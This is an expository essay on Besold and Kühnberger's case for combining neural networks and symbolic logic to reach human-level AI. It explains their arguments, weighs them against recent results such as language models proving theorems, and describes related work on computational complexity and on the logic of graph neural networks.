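# Tarek R. Besold's case for combining neural networks and logic to reach human-level AI

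## Neural networks, symbolic systems and the attempt to join them

Around 2015 the cognitive scientists Tarek R. Besold and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger argued that artificial intelligence with the broad abilities of a human requires a single system that combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which reason with explicit rules. Research that joins the two is called neural-symbolic integration, or neurosymbolic AI.

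Both men then worked at the Institute of Cognitive Science in Osnabrück, Germany. Besold came to the subject from mathematics. In a 2024 interview for Sony AI's *Sights on AI*, he recalled that he first wanted to understand the human mind by trying to recreate it. His early work included an overview of computer models of analogy-making. Kühnberger had also worked on analogy and, with Gust and Geibel, on networks that learn theories written in logic. *Towards Integrated Neural-Symbolic Systems for Human-Level AI* (September 2015), Besold and Kühnberger's main joint article, proposed two research programs, one on why methods that are equivalent in theory perform so differently in practice, and the other on an agent that links its sensing to abstract reasoning.

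### One rule and one unit

A symbolic system represents knowledge as explicit expressions and reasons by manipulating them. Take the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent:

parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z) → grandparent(X, Z)

In the rule, X, Y and Z are variables that can stand for any person. Suppose the system also holds two facts, that Ann is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Cleo. It matches Ann to X, Ben to Y and Cleo to Z, and concludes that Ann is a grandparent of Cleo, without needing any examples of grandparents. A programmer can find the rule, read it and correct it. But somebody has to write down the rule and the facts first, and the program as it stands cannot use a photograph of Ann holding Ben.

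A neural network is a system of connected numerical units whose connection strengths, called weights, change in response to examples. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the products. In the simplest kind, the unit then outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. Let 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false", and give one such unit two inputs, A and B, each with a weight of 1:

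| A | B | Sum | Output, threshold 1.5 | Output, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes "A and B" when its threshold is 1.5 and "A or B" when it is 0.5. Hitzler (2012), in lecture slides on the field, adds "not", which uses a single input with weight −1 and a threshold of −0.5. An input of 1 gives a sum of −1, which is below the threshold, so the output is 0. An input of 0 gives a sum of 0, which is above the threshold, so the output is 1.

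Connected units can compute any formula of propositional logic, the logic of complete statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". For example, no single unit of this kind can compute "A or B, but not both", but three together can. The first computes "A or B", the second computes "A and B", and the third takes their outputs with weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, so it fires only when the first is on and the second is off. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts worked out the correspondence between such units and logic in 1943. In their fourteen-author survey *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) call McCulloch and Pitts's work arguably the first neural-symbolic system.

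The grandparent rule is harder because it has variables. One unit can stand for "Ann is a parent of Ben" and another for "Ben is a parent of Cleo", and both can feed an "and" unit that stands for "Ann is a grandparent of Cleo". But these units cover only those three people. Covering a village of 100 people this way takes 970,200 "and" units, one for every ordered choice of three people, while the symbolic system needs one line. In 1988 the computer scientist John McCarthy complained about roughly this limitation, which he called the "propositional fixation" of neural networks. Researchers later found ways to encode richer logics in networks, including parts of first-order logic, which has variables. Yet in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues (2015) conceded that the main proposals for first-order logic had worked only on small examples and that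 attempts to make them useful in practice had so far failed.

What the network offers in return is learning. Nobody has to choose the numbers by hand: a training procedure compares the output with the right answer and shifts the weights and thresholds a little to shrink the error. Suppose that training lowers the threshold of the "and" unit in small steps from 1.5. Nothing visible happens until the threshold drops below 1, at which point the unit starts to compute "or". A gradual numerical change has turned one logical statement into another. (Most modern networks use units with a smooth response in place of the sharp threshold, which makes it easier to work out in which direction to shift each weight.)

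In these small examples, every unit stands for a statement that a person can read. Large trained networks are seldom laid out this way. What a network has learned about dogs, for instance, may be stored as a pattern of numbers across thousands of units, none of which need stand for "dog" or any other concept. Information stored in this way is subsymbolic. Besold and Kühnberger describe the usual contrast by comparing the symbolic side to a conventional computer, which works through separate steps one after another and keeps each item in its own place, and the subsymbolic side to a physical system in which many continuous quantities change at once. In the short 2015 paper, Besold and nine co-authors listed understanding how subsymbolic activity spread widely across the brain gives rise to symbolic behaviour, such as language and logical reasoning, as one of the key challenges.

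Researchers disagree about what separates symbolic from subsymbolic systems. At a 2014 seminar in which Besold and Kühnberger took part, a working group discussed the two terms and ended with a list of questions. Its chair, Tsvi Achler of IBM, wrote in the seminar's report, edited by d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, that people who work on networks define the terms differently from people who work on logic, and that the seminar had not fully resolved the matter. He counted a network as symbolic if it has a unit for "zebra" that keeps its connections to "stripes" and "four legs" when the network learns about another animal. By that definition, some neural networks are already symbolic systems, so the two approaches that Besold and Kühnberger wanted to join already overlap.

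Human-level AI, the goal of the whole argument, is defined even more loosely. The 2017 survey describes it as the quest for artificially created entities with human-like abilities. It contrasts this with "expert AI", meaning specialised methods for particular tasks such as game playing or computer vision, which it praises as a worthwhile and successful pursuit. The definition of human-level AI gives an aim but doesn't list the abilities required or set a level of performance, so anyone judging whether a given system confirms or refutes the thesis has to supply their own test.

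### What it means to integrate them

The easiest way to combine the two kinds of system is a loose hybrid, in which they remain separate modules that exchange inputs and outputs. For example, a network takes a picture and outputs the word "dog", and a logic program then applies its rules about dogs. If further training changes which animals the network labels as dogs, the logic program stays the same.

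In full integration, the neural and symbolic levels correspond, so that a change in one produces a matching change in the other. The threshold unit is a small example. Lowering its threshold below 1 changes the rule it represents from "A and B" to "A or B", and making that change to the rule determines where the threshold must be set. A diagram in Hitzler's slides shows the hybrid approach as a connectionist (neural) system beside a symbolic one, and the integrated approach as a single connectionist system with symbolic input and output. Besold and Kühnberger's design is less compact. It keeps several layers, and they want changes in any layer to spread to the rest. Much of their case depends on their judgment that loose hybrids are insufficient for human-level AI.

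In the 2017 survey, Besold and his co-authors call their preferred kind of system a "tightly-coupled hybrid". The term can mislead, because the system they describe is integrated in the sense above. It is a network that is continuous by nature and has a clear logical interpretation.

They also describe a cycle for such systems. First, an algorithm translates existing symbolic knowledge into a network, which then learns more from examples. Running the trained network counts as reasoning. Finally, another algorithm extracts symbolic knowledge from the network, so that people can check it, maintain it or use it as the starting point for a new task.

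The survey's most detailed illustration is a system by Leo de Penning and colleagues for assessing learner drivers in a simulator, the Neural Symbolic Cognitive Agent. One of its rules concerns a car that approaches an intersection. Roughly, the car counts as approaching if it has been moving towards the intersection ever since it came within a certain distance of it. To insert such a rule, the designers first have to remove the "ever since", because the network can only look back one moment in time. They split the rule in two:

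- the statement is true now if the car has just come within the distance;
- it is also true now if the car is moving towards the intersection and the statement was true a moment ago.

In the network, input units represent the observations (moving, within the distance), a hidden unit represents the whole statement, and a connection from the hidden unit back to itself carries its value from the moment before.

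Through training, the network learns what the experts could not specify, such as how near "within a certain distance" is. The answer varies with the situation and with the driver who gives it. The network observes many approaches, compares what it inferred with what it observed, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference, which in effect gives the vague distance a value. When the system runs, it selects the rules that best fit the current observations and infers what it has not observed, including the score that an instructor would award. Extraction turns what it has learned back into rules about time that an instructor can read.

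De Penning and colleagues tried the system on five students, each of whom drove five test scenarios. It received 43 measurements from the simulator, such as speed, gear and the positions of other cars, along with scores from three driving instructors, and it learned to give scores similar to theirs. The trial is useful evidence that one system can go through the cycle in real time, but it is slight evidence about human-level AI because it covered one narrow skill and five drivers. The survey itself calls for more evaluation by driving experts.

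Extraction gave the most trouble at scale. In a 2015 paper, ten researchers listed effective extraction from large networks as an open challenge, because it takes a lot of computation and the resulting descriptions are seldom compact. Besold and Kühnberger wrote more bluntly that rule extraction relieves the black-box character of networks "only to a minimal degree". Full integration requires knowledge to pass both ways between networks and symbolic systems, so this is a central weakness in the plan.

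### From a position paper to a workshop

The argument predates Besold's work on it. Hitzler and Kühnberger made it in *The Importance of Being Neural-Symbolic*, a two-page position paper they presented in March 2009 at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Arlington, Virginia. Artificial general intelligence is much the same goal as human-level AI, and they wrote that significant progress towards it requires "the unification of neural and symbolic approaches". They added that they knew of no work in the field, including their own, that was driven mainly by that goal.

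Eight years later much of this text reappeared in the 2017 survey, which they both co-wrote. "Artificial general intelligence" became "human-level AI" and "unification" became "reconciliation". The claim that neural systems are "hard if not impossible" to understand symbolically became the weaker claim that this is hard and takes a great deal of theory and engineering. The claim that there is no viable alternative to symbolic approaches for encoding complex tasks was kept almost word for word. The plainest statement of the thesis therefore comes from Hitzler and Kühnberger, who wrote it before deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) had transformed the field. Besold later put his name to it with thirteen others in the 2017 survey, which its abstract describes as a review of "the personal ideas and views of several researchers".

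Researchers in the field met from 14 to 19 September 2014 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre for computer science seminars in Germany. Besold chaired the last morning. Dagstuhl's programme also lists a talk that morning by Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, but the seminar's report does not list him as a participant. The short paper with ten authors, including Besold and Kühnberger, summarised the discussions for a symposium at Stanford in March 2015. The article by Besold and Kühnberger alone followed in September. Its program on computational differences started with a paper by Besold, while its agent design draws on a larger proposal that the two had written with Artur d'Avila Garcez, Alessandro Saffiotti, Martin Fischer and Alan Bundy.

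Besold, d'Avila Garcez, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the neural-network researcher Risto Miikkulainen organised a workshop on combining neural and symbolic methods at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, in Montreal on 11 and 12 December 2015. In their mission statement, in NIPS's *Cognitive Computation* (2015), the organisers wrote that neural methods had largely supplanted symbolic ones. They aimed to "close the gap between the two paradigms" and to formulate a unified approach inspired by current understanding of human thought. Besold opened the programme with a twenty-minute talk, "Neural-symbolic integration: Challenges, promises, perspectives, ideas".

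The speakers came from both symbolic AI and neural network research. Stephen Muggleton works on programs that learn logical rules from examples, and Michael Witbrock came from Cycorp, a company known for writing common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Antoine Bordes of Facebook AI Research and Greg Wayne of DeepMind represented deep learning. Bordes had helped to create memory networks and Wayne the Neural Turing Machine, two designs that give a network a memory to read from and write to. Besold and Kühnberger had cited both designs that autumn as signs that neural network research was moving closer to symbolic systems. The organisers also thanked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for his support. Taking part or offering support did not imply agreement with the thesis, since a researcher can be willing to discuss integration and still expect networks to succeed without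 it.

Marcus chaired the first morning, gave the last invited talk and edited the *Proceedings of the NIPS Workshop on Cognitive Computation* (2016) with the other three organisers. He did not co-write the 2015 article or the 2017 survey, so his arguments about the limits of deep learning are not evidence of what Besold thought.

The survey appeared online in November 2017 and later became the first chapter of a book, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence: The State of the Art*, edited by Hitzler and Md Kamruzzaman Sarker. In an opening note, Besold and colleagues explain that they left the text mostly unchanged and offer it as a historical perspective from before 2017, so its argument predates large language models. Besold is still interested in the subject, but his rationale is now more modest. In the 2024 interview he expected neurosymbolic systems to arise where data are scarce and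 errors have serious consequences, as in science, and where experts such as chemists or physicians can supply rules that a network would otherwise have to learn.

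## Whether networks alone or logic alone can reach human-level AI

The case for joining the two kinds of system starts from a fact about people: their minds run on neurons, and they can do algebra. In the 2017 survey, Besold and colleagues build it from two premises:

1. The mind runs on a network of neurons, so nobody who hopes to build human-level AI can ignore the neural side of intelligence.
2. Researchers model complex tasks and abstract thought by manipulating symbols, in structures such as trees, graphs and grammars, and at present there is "no viable alternative".

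They conclude that significant progress towards human-level AI requires the reconciliation of neural and symbolic approaches, in theory and in working models.

The first premise is meant to rule out logic alone. They reason that if the mind emerges from the brain, networks should be a suitable medium for AI too, and that the way networks learn makes a system robust enough to cope with common-sense knowledge. They credit the computer scientist Leslie Valiant with the argument that a purely symbolic approach would fall short. The second premise rules out networks alone, at least for now. In their 2015 article, Besold and Kühnberger start from the same contrast between the brain's signal processing and the mind's abstract reasoning, then list practical weaknesses on each side, which are easier to test than claims about the mind.

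### The weaknesses on each side

In a logic-based system, somebody has to supply the rules, and most rules about everyday life have exceptions. Cyc, Cycorp's hand-written store of common sense, dates from 1984 and now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). One of its rules of thumb is that people love their children, but some people don't, and in classical logic a single counterexample makes a universal rule false. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, calls the attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

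One remedy is to give each rule a weight, as in Markov logic, which the 2017 survey covers at length. For example, if the rule that friends share smoking habits has a weight of 1.1, a pair of friends who break it makes a situation less probable by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, rather than impossible. The best weights usually come from data, though, so the remedy already moves logic some way towards statistics.

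Logical models can also grow too large to be believable accounts of thought. A standard way to model what a person knows is to list every state of the world compatible with it. If the person is unsure about 30 independent yes-or-no facts, the list has more than a billion entries, and nobody reasons by going through that many possibilities. Sensor data make the list much longer. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, of which there are 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

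Besold and Kühnberger grant that networks are better than symbolic systems at learning, tolerating faults and generalising to similar inputs. Their main complaint is that networks are opaque. They accept that statistical methods can explain a network used only as a statistical tool, for example by estimating how much each input contributes to the output, but argue that these methods don't reveal the rules and processes at work inside. A second complaint, common throughout the field, is that networks struggle with variables.

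### One rule, a billion instances

The grandparent rule, which took nearly a million "and" units for a village of 100 people, has a billion instances for 1,000 people, because X, Y and Z can each be any of the 1,000 (counting combinations in which the same person appears twice). In discussing Markov logic, Besold and colleagues give the same figure for the rule that friends of friends are friends. In both cases, the system replaces one general rule with a separate copy for every combination of individuals. This dependence on copies is the "propositional fixation" that McCarthy complained about.

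The copies make the network worse at learning as well as larger. If each one has its own weights, what the network learns about Ann, Ben and Cleo doesn't help it with the other 997 people. The survey gives a similar example from language, in which a network that codes words by their position has to learn "John" once for "John loves Jane" and again for "Jane loves John".

A person avoids this by variable binding, which means attaching a value to a variable for as long as a piece of reasoning lasts. In the grandparent rule, Y has to stand for Ben in both conditions. A longer proof may use the same rule twice with different people, and the two sets of values must not get mixed up. It isn't obvious how a network whose units all work at the same time could bind variables this way.

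Two accounts from 2015 differ on how far researchers had got, but both can be true because modal logic goes beyond propositional logic without reaching full first-order logic. Besold and Kühnberger wrote that the propositional fixation "has been overcome", and cited networks that implement modal and temporal logics (logics of possibility and of time). That same year, they co-wrote a ten-author paper with d'Avila Garcez and others, in which the group admitted that the first-order systems had worked only on small examples. The 2017 survey equates propositional modal logic with the part of first-order logic that uses two variables, but the grandparent rule needs three. The group suggested in the ten-author paper that further progress might require logics of intermediate strength, and still called reasoning with variables a central question.

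Gadi Pinkas, one of the survey's authors, and his colleagues developed a network for this kind of rule. It treats reasoning as a search for the state that breaks the fewest constraints. The constraint "if X and Y, then Z", for instance, carries a penalty of X × Y × (1 − Z), which equals 1 when X and Y are true and Z is false, and 0 otherwise. The network adjusts its units to reduce the total penalty, and a state with the lowest possible penalty represents a proof. Instead of a unit for every combination of people, the network has a small pool of general-purpose "binders" that act as pointers. Two items belong together when one binder points to both.

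Given the rule that everyone's mother is a parent, and a query about who is a grandparent of Anne, the network can bind the unknown to "the mother of the mother of Anne" and produce a five-step proof. The working memory it needs grows with n × log k, where n is the length of the proof and k is the number of stored facts and rules. For a proof of the same length, going from a thousand stored items to a million only doubles the memory needed, which addresses the problem of the billion instances. The search is the weak point because the network can oscillate or get stuck in a state that is better than its neighbours but isn't a proof, and it isn't guaranteed to find a solution in finite time.

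### Whether the conclusion follows

The brain is a neural system that handles symbols without having had a logic program added to it. The premise about the brain was meant to show that logic alone falls short, but it also suggests that some kind of network can be enough. It doesn't show that artificial networks, with their much simpler units and present training methods, are of that kind, since evolution may have given the brain a structure that training on examples would not produce. But then the open question is which network to build, and the premise gives no reason to think that the answer involves logic.

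The premise also doesn't quite exclude logic, because one mind running on neurons doesn't prove that every mind must. Besold and Kühnberger themselves regard neural and logical systems as equivalent in principle. The argument against logic alone has to rest on its practical problems with learning, exceptions and size, which are strong grounds.

The second premise conflates using symbols to describe what a thinker does with building symbols into the thinker. The survey reports an old dispute in psychology that illustrates the difference. Children learning English pick up the rule that adding "-ed" makes a past tense, along with exceptions such as "ran". One camp holds that they acquire a symbolic rule. The other holds that a network can learn the same pattern from examples, with no rule built in. On the second view, "add -ed" describes the result well, but no builder had to supply it. Besold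 and colleagues come close to conceding this point when they say that networks may be able to model abilities such as planning and rule-following, though this might not be "the most natural method of description".

Besold and his coauthors have a good reply, which is that their preferred system is entirely a neural network, and logic is a way of interpreting it. They never wanted to add a separate logic engine to a network. A brain that handles symbols is therefore an example of what they want and doesn't count against their case.

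The reply makes the thesis ambiguous. On the weak reading, a human-level system must be able to handle symbols somehow. Hardly anyone denies that, and a plain network that learned to handle symbols would satisfy it. On the strong reading, the builders must design the correspondence between network and logic so that they can translate in both directions. Only the strong reading gives a reason to pursue Besold and Kühnberger's research programs, and the brain is not evidence for it, since nobody can read a person's rules off their neurons.

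### "Way outside the scope", from 2009 to 2021

The argument also depends on a judgment of what neural networks could do at the time. In their 2009 position paper, Hitzler and Kühnberger wrote that representing and manipulating symbolic knowledge "at the level required for AGI is way outside the scope" of current neural approaches. The 2017 survey repeats the sentence, but it refers to human-level AI instead of AGI, applies the manipulation to "complex data structures", and adds "Therefore" at the start. Besold and colleagues kept the 2017 wording in their 2021 book chapter. They presented the chapter as a historical document, so keeping the wording doesn't show that they had assessed the networks of 2021 and reached the same view, but readers could easily take "current" to mean 2021.

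The added "Therefore" is a bigger problem than the repetition. According to the preceding sentences, it is hard to understand networks symbolically, and nobody knows how symbol processing emerges from neural activity. Neither point implies that networks can't process symbols. A network might process them well even if its builders have no idea how. The 2009 paper listed the three statements together without inferring one from the others.

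The survey's next section contains evidence against a broad version of the verdict. Besold and colleagues describe purely neural systems that write sentences about pictures, and they accept this as proof that networks can take on a conceptually symbolic task. They also report on networks that invented a way of communicating to solve two classic logic riddles as a team, and call this a "genuinely symbolic capacity". The verdict therefore depends on what "at the level required" means, and they don't specify that level.

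### Learning against built-in knowledge

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018, two months after the survey appeared. Belle and Marcus cite it and the survey's book version for six limits of purely neural models. They write that such models handle structured reasoning badly, need a lot of data, don't easily incorporate expert knowledge, provide no explanations or guarantees, and fail when the world no longer resembles their training data.

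Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, took nearly the opposite position in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Scientific American summarises his argument as follows: researchers have tried since the 1950s to give computers human insights about the world, and their systems have repeatedly lost to ones that put raw data and computing power into "search and learning". Critics answer that Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a network with a symbolic tree of legal moves. This misses part of Sutton's point, because he favours search and objects to knowledge that people put in by hand. His objection does count against the neural-symbolic cycle, which begins by translating existing rules into a network. In 2025 he repeated that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

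Hand-built structure helps when examples are scarce. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, worked on a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account, a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her system, in which a network recognises the objects and a symbolic program reasons about them, needs a tenth as many, and with a hundredth as many it reaches 92%. Sutton could accept all of this, because his claim is about which methods work best once data and computing power are plentiful.

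Many respondents sided with Marcus when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community. The survey asked for the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. Only about 260 of the survey's 475 respondents, slightly over 55%, chose to take the questions on reasoning. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because they could refer to a share of the code, the computation or the ideas. Only 23.7% thought that a process needs a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

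A second result from the survey gets more attention. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing AI systems would produce artificial general intelligence. That is a weaker claim than the one in the survey by Besold and colleagues, because a researcher can doubt that bigger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect a better network to succeed without a symbolic component. AAAI published both figures in March 2025, before the strongest evidence on either side appeared.

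### Puzzles and proofs

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of language models trained to reason at length before they answer. The researchers gave the models puzzles whose size they could control, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Critics replied that some of the solutions were too long for the models to write out and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Belle and Marcus cite the study as evidence that language models struggle to carry out procedures precisely. It is some evidence of that, but a person who had to recite 32,767 moves would slip too, so the results are weak evidence about whether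 a network can reason at a human level.

Mathematics is a better test, and the evidence from it changed within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Belle and Marcus count both as neuro-symbolic, because a language model proposes steps and a symbolic system works through or checks them. AlphaProof used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every line of a proof. A year later an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. According to a post on the Lean users' forum (*Zulip Chat Archive*), the model had no tools, code, internet access or Lean, and OpenAI had not trained it mainly for the Olympiad.

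OpenAI then announced that a model had settled a research question about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no scaffolding to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results from one model, which cost roughly $2,000 in computation altogether. The model translated its arguments into Lean only after it had found them and people had written them up as manuscripts with its help.

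Proving theorems is about as abstract and symbolic as human thought gets, and for this work neither the old verdict nor "no viable alternative" still holds. A defender of the thesis can fairly say that these models constantly read and write symbols, in the form of words and equations, which supports the weak reading. The strong reading is harder to defend, because a general-purpose model that learned mathematics along with everything else is very different from a network whose designers matched its states to a logic. Belle and Marcus argue that substituting one variable for another is a hallmark of logical reasoning, and that a logical solver separate from the language model therefore looks "unavoidable". But models have found proofs without one.

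Difficulty with variables also no longer limits what networks can do in mathematics. A proof that passes Lean's check uses every variable consistently throughout. However, a correct proof doesn't show how the models keep track of the values internally.

Symbolic tools still provide reliability that neural networks lack. AAAI describes the reasoning of language models as plausible reasoning, which comes with no guarantee of correctness, and a fluent argument may contain a mistake that nobody notices. The proof assistant Lean supplies that guarantee by checking the network's finished output. This is a good reason to use symbolic software alongside a network, but it doesn't require the two to correspond internally.

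Neural models also remain opaque, which Belle and Marcus still list among their limits. The new proofs cast doubt on the assumption that explicit symbols would solve this problem. The computer scientist Henry Yuen read OpenAI's write-up of a result in his own field, quantum complexity theory, and found the key idea deep in the paper with no explanation of why it mattered. There was also a Lean version with every step explicit. "But that doesn't give me any understanding," Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He was discussing a proof, not the inside of a network, but readers of rules extracted from a large network could also find that they can check every line without seeing why it works.

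## Why methods that are equivalent in theory perform differently

In theory, neural networks and symbolic systems can solve the same problems using broadly similar computing resources. In practice, networks have been better at learning and generalisation, and symbolic systems at high-level reasoning. In 2015 Besold and Kühnberger knew of no general explanation for this mismatch, and their first research program was a plan to find one. Besold had introduced it in "Same same, but different?", a paper for that year's International Workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning.

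### What the equivalence results establish

One kind of equivalence concerns computability, or which problems a system can solve if it has unlimited time and memory. In theory, a network that works with infinitely precise numbers can compute things that no ordinary computer can. Nobody can build such a network, because every physical device is noisy and the noise obscures the later digits. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann argued that a finite number of digits is enough, but Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2014) point out in *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* that the number needed grows without limit as computations get longer. Among machines that people could build, networks and symbolic programs can compute the same things, and Besold and Kühnberger call them equivalent in this sense.

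Besold and Kühnberger also draw on a stronger claim, Peter van Emde Boas's Invariance Thesis. According to this thesis, the resources needed to run a computation on any two realistic machines differ by at most a polynomial overhead, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved the thesis, but it holds for every machine that engineers know how to build. Iris van Rooij applied the idea to models of the mind in 2008. It also covers networks, even though their units all work at once, because a device with 1,000 parallel channels is at most 1,000 times as fast as a device with one. If each added item doubles the computation a problem requires, the faster device can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

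Besold and Kühnberger objected that "polynomial" covers too wide a range of running times. On a machine that performs a million steps a second, a method that takes 1,000 steps finishes in a millisecond. A method that takes the square of that number of steps needs a second, the cube about 17 minutes, and the fourth power more than 11 days. All four methods are equivalent up to polynomial overhead, but only the fastest is much use to a robot that has to catch a falling cup.

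The remaining result is a 2005 proof by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb about nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, unlike in classical logic. For example, one can conclude that an animal flies because it is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. Isaac and colleagues show how a three-unit network can do this. The "bird" unit excites the "fly" unit, and the "penguin" unit inhibits the "fly" unit at least as strongly.

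Leitgeb's proof covers dynamical systems in general, meaning any set of states with a rule that takes each state to the next. He assigns a state to each statement and orders the states by how much information they contain. The conditional "birds normally fly" holds if the system, when put into the state for "bird", settles into a state that contains the state for "flies". Leitgeb proved that the conditionals that hold in such a system always obey the rules of a certain nonmonotonic logic. Conversely, he proved that for every consistent set of conditionals that is complete under those rules, some dynamical system produces exactly that set. A statement can correspond to a pattern across many units, so the result applies to subsymbolic information too.

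The proof shows that a matching system exists but, as Besold and Kühnberger complain, gives no method for building it. Isaac and colleagues also question one of its assumptions, since nobody knows whether the states of real networks have the ordering that Leitgeb assumes.

They also notice a tension between this result and the results about computation time. In classical logic, drawing conclusions from simple if-then rules takes polynomial time. In several common nonmonotonic logics, the same task is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Using a neural network does not remove this difficulty. In *A Computational Perspective on Neural-Symbolic Integration*, Šír argues that solving symbolic problems with a fully general neural-symbolic system is as hard as solving them symbolically, and that many systems look efficient because their designers have dropped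 some of the symbolic abilities without saying so. Isaac and colleagues suggest that people manage because everyday life presents them mostly with easy cases. If so, researchers need to know what makes a case easy, which they cannot learn from measures of difficulty based only on the size of the problem.

### The three stages of the program

Besold and Kühnberger suspected that time and memory, the standard measures of resource use, suit conventional computers better than networks. The program therefore begins with a search for other resources to measure. For networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in short pulses as brain cells do, they suggest counting the pulses or measuring how quickly the network settles. They prefer measures that have a counterpart in symbolic logic. The number of pulses determines how much energy a network uses, but logic has nothing that corresponds to energy.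 Settling speed is more promising because, they suggest, it might correspond to the number of inference steps in a proof, though they do not work out an example.

The next stage applies three methods from theoretical computer science to symbolic systems. Parameterized complexity measures how the computation needed to solve a problem depends on a chosen feature of the problem as well as on its size. Descriptive complexity classifies problems by how expressive a logical language must be to define them. Proof complexity measures the length of the shortest proof of a statement in a given formal system.

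Besold and Kühnberger wanted to start with parameterized complexity. Suppose a reasoning method takes 2^k × n steps, where n is the number of facts and k is the number of exceptions among them. With 1,000 facts and 10 exceptions, it takes about a million steps, or one second on the machine above. With 40 exceptions, it takes about 35 years. The method would be excellent for one task and useless for another with the same number of facts, which is the kind of difference the program was meant to explain.

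In the last stage, researchers would look for constructive correspondences between particular logics and particular types of network. Besold and Kühnberger ask, for instance, whether a change in a network's structure systematically corresponds to a change of logic. Full integration needs these correspondences, but they would be useful even without it. If one type of network is known to do well at a task, its logical counterpart is a good candidate for the same task. In the 2017 survey, Besold and colleagues still presented the program as a suggestion.

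The list of resources does not include training data. Besold and Kühnberger use "sample complexity" to mean the number of times a user must sample the states of a network to get a reliable answer, when the network never settles into one state but keeps moving among many at random. It is therefore a resource used in running a finished network. In machine learning, the term usually means the number of examples a system needs in order to learn something.

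This is a serious gap, because one of the things they wanted to explain is why networks are better at learning. The equivalence results compare finished systems, not how they were built. Two systems could match in speed, memory use and every other resource they need to run, yet one might take a week to train and the other years of expert work to build. Besold and Kühnberger hope that correspondences would help symbolic systems learn as networks do, but their program doesn't measure learning.

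### A logic for networks that work on graphs

Other researchers, with different aims, have since proved correspondences of the kind the last stage called for. One of the clearest is in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020). A graph neural network works on data made of nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node holds a list of numbers. In each layer, every node combines its list with those of its immediate neighbours, and after the last layer the network labels each node true or false.

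The theorem assumes that connections have no direction, every node has one colour from a finite set, and the number of layers is the same for every graph. It covers properties of nodes that first-order logic can define. A network counts as computing a property only if it labels every node of every possible graph correctly.

The matching logic is graded modal logic, which builds statements about a node from the node's colour using "not", "and" and "at least N neighbours satisfy this statement". Barceló and colleagues proved that a graph neural network of this kind can compute a first-order property if and only if graded modal logic can express it.

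To turn a formula into a network, they reserve one number at each node for each part of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Simple arithmetic then computes each part from the smaller ones, and the network raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1:

- "not A" is 1 − A;
- "A and B" is A + B − 1;
- "at least N neighbours satisfy A" is the sum of A over the neighbours, minus (N − 1).

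For example, a network can check whether a node is red and has at least two blue neighbours. It first subtracts 1 from the number of blue neighbours. For a red node with three blue neighbours, this gives 3 − 1 = 2, which the network lowers to 1. Combining this with the 1 for "red" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the node has the property. If the red node has only one blue neighbour, the first step gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the final result is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the node doesn't have the property. The number of layers depends on the formula but not on the size of the graph.

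The other half of the theorem sets a limit on what these networks can compute. Information moves one connection per layer, so in a five-layer network, a node's output cannot depend on anything more than five connections away. The network therefore cannot compute a property such as "somewhere in this graph there is a node with no neighbours", however it combines its numbers. Barceló and colleagues removed this limit by giving every node a summary of the whole graph in each layer, in addition to the information from its neighbours. The extended networks can compute every property definable in a richer logic, which has two variables and can express counts.

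They also trained both types on artificial graphs. On properties that need information about the whole graph, the basic networks struggled to fit even their training data, while the extended ones also succeeded on graphs larger than any they had trained on. Here a theorem about logic explained a practical difference in performance, as Besold and Kühnberger had hoped such theorems would, although the difference was between two types of neural network.

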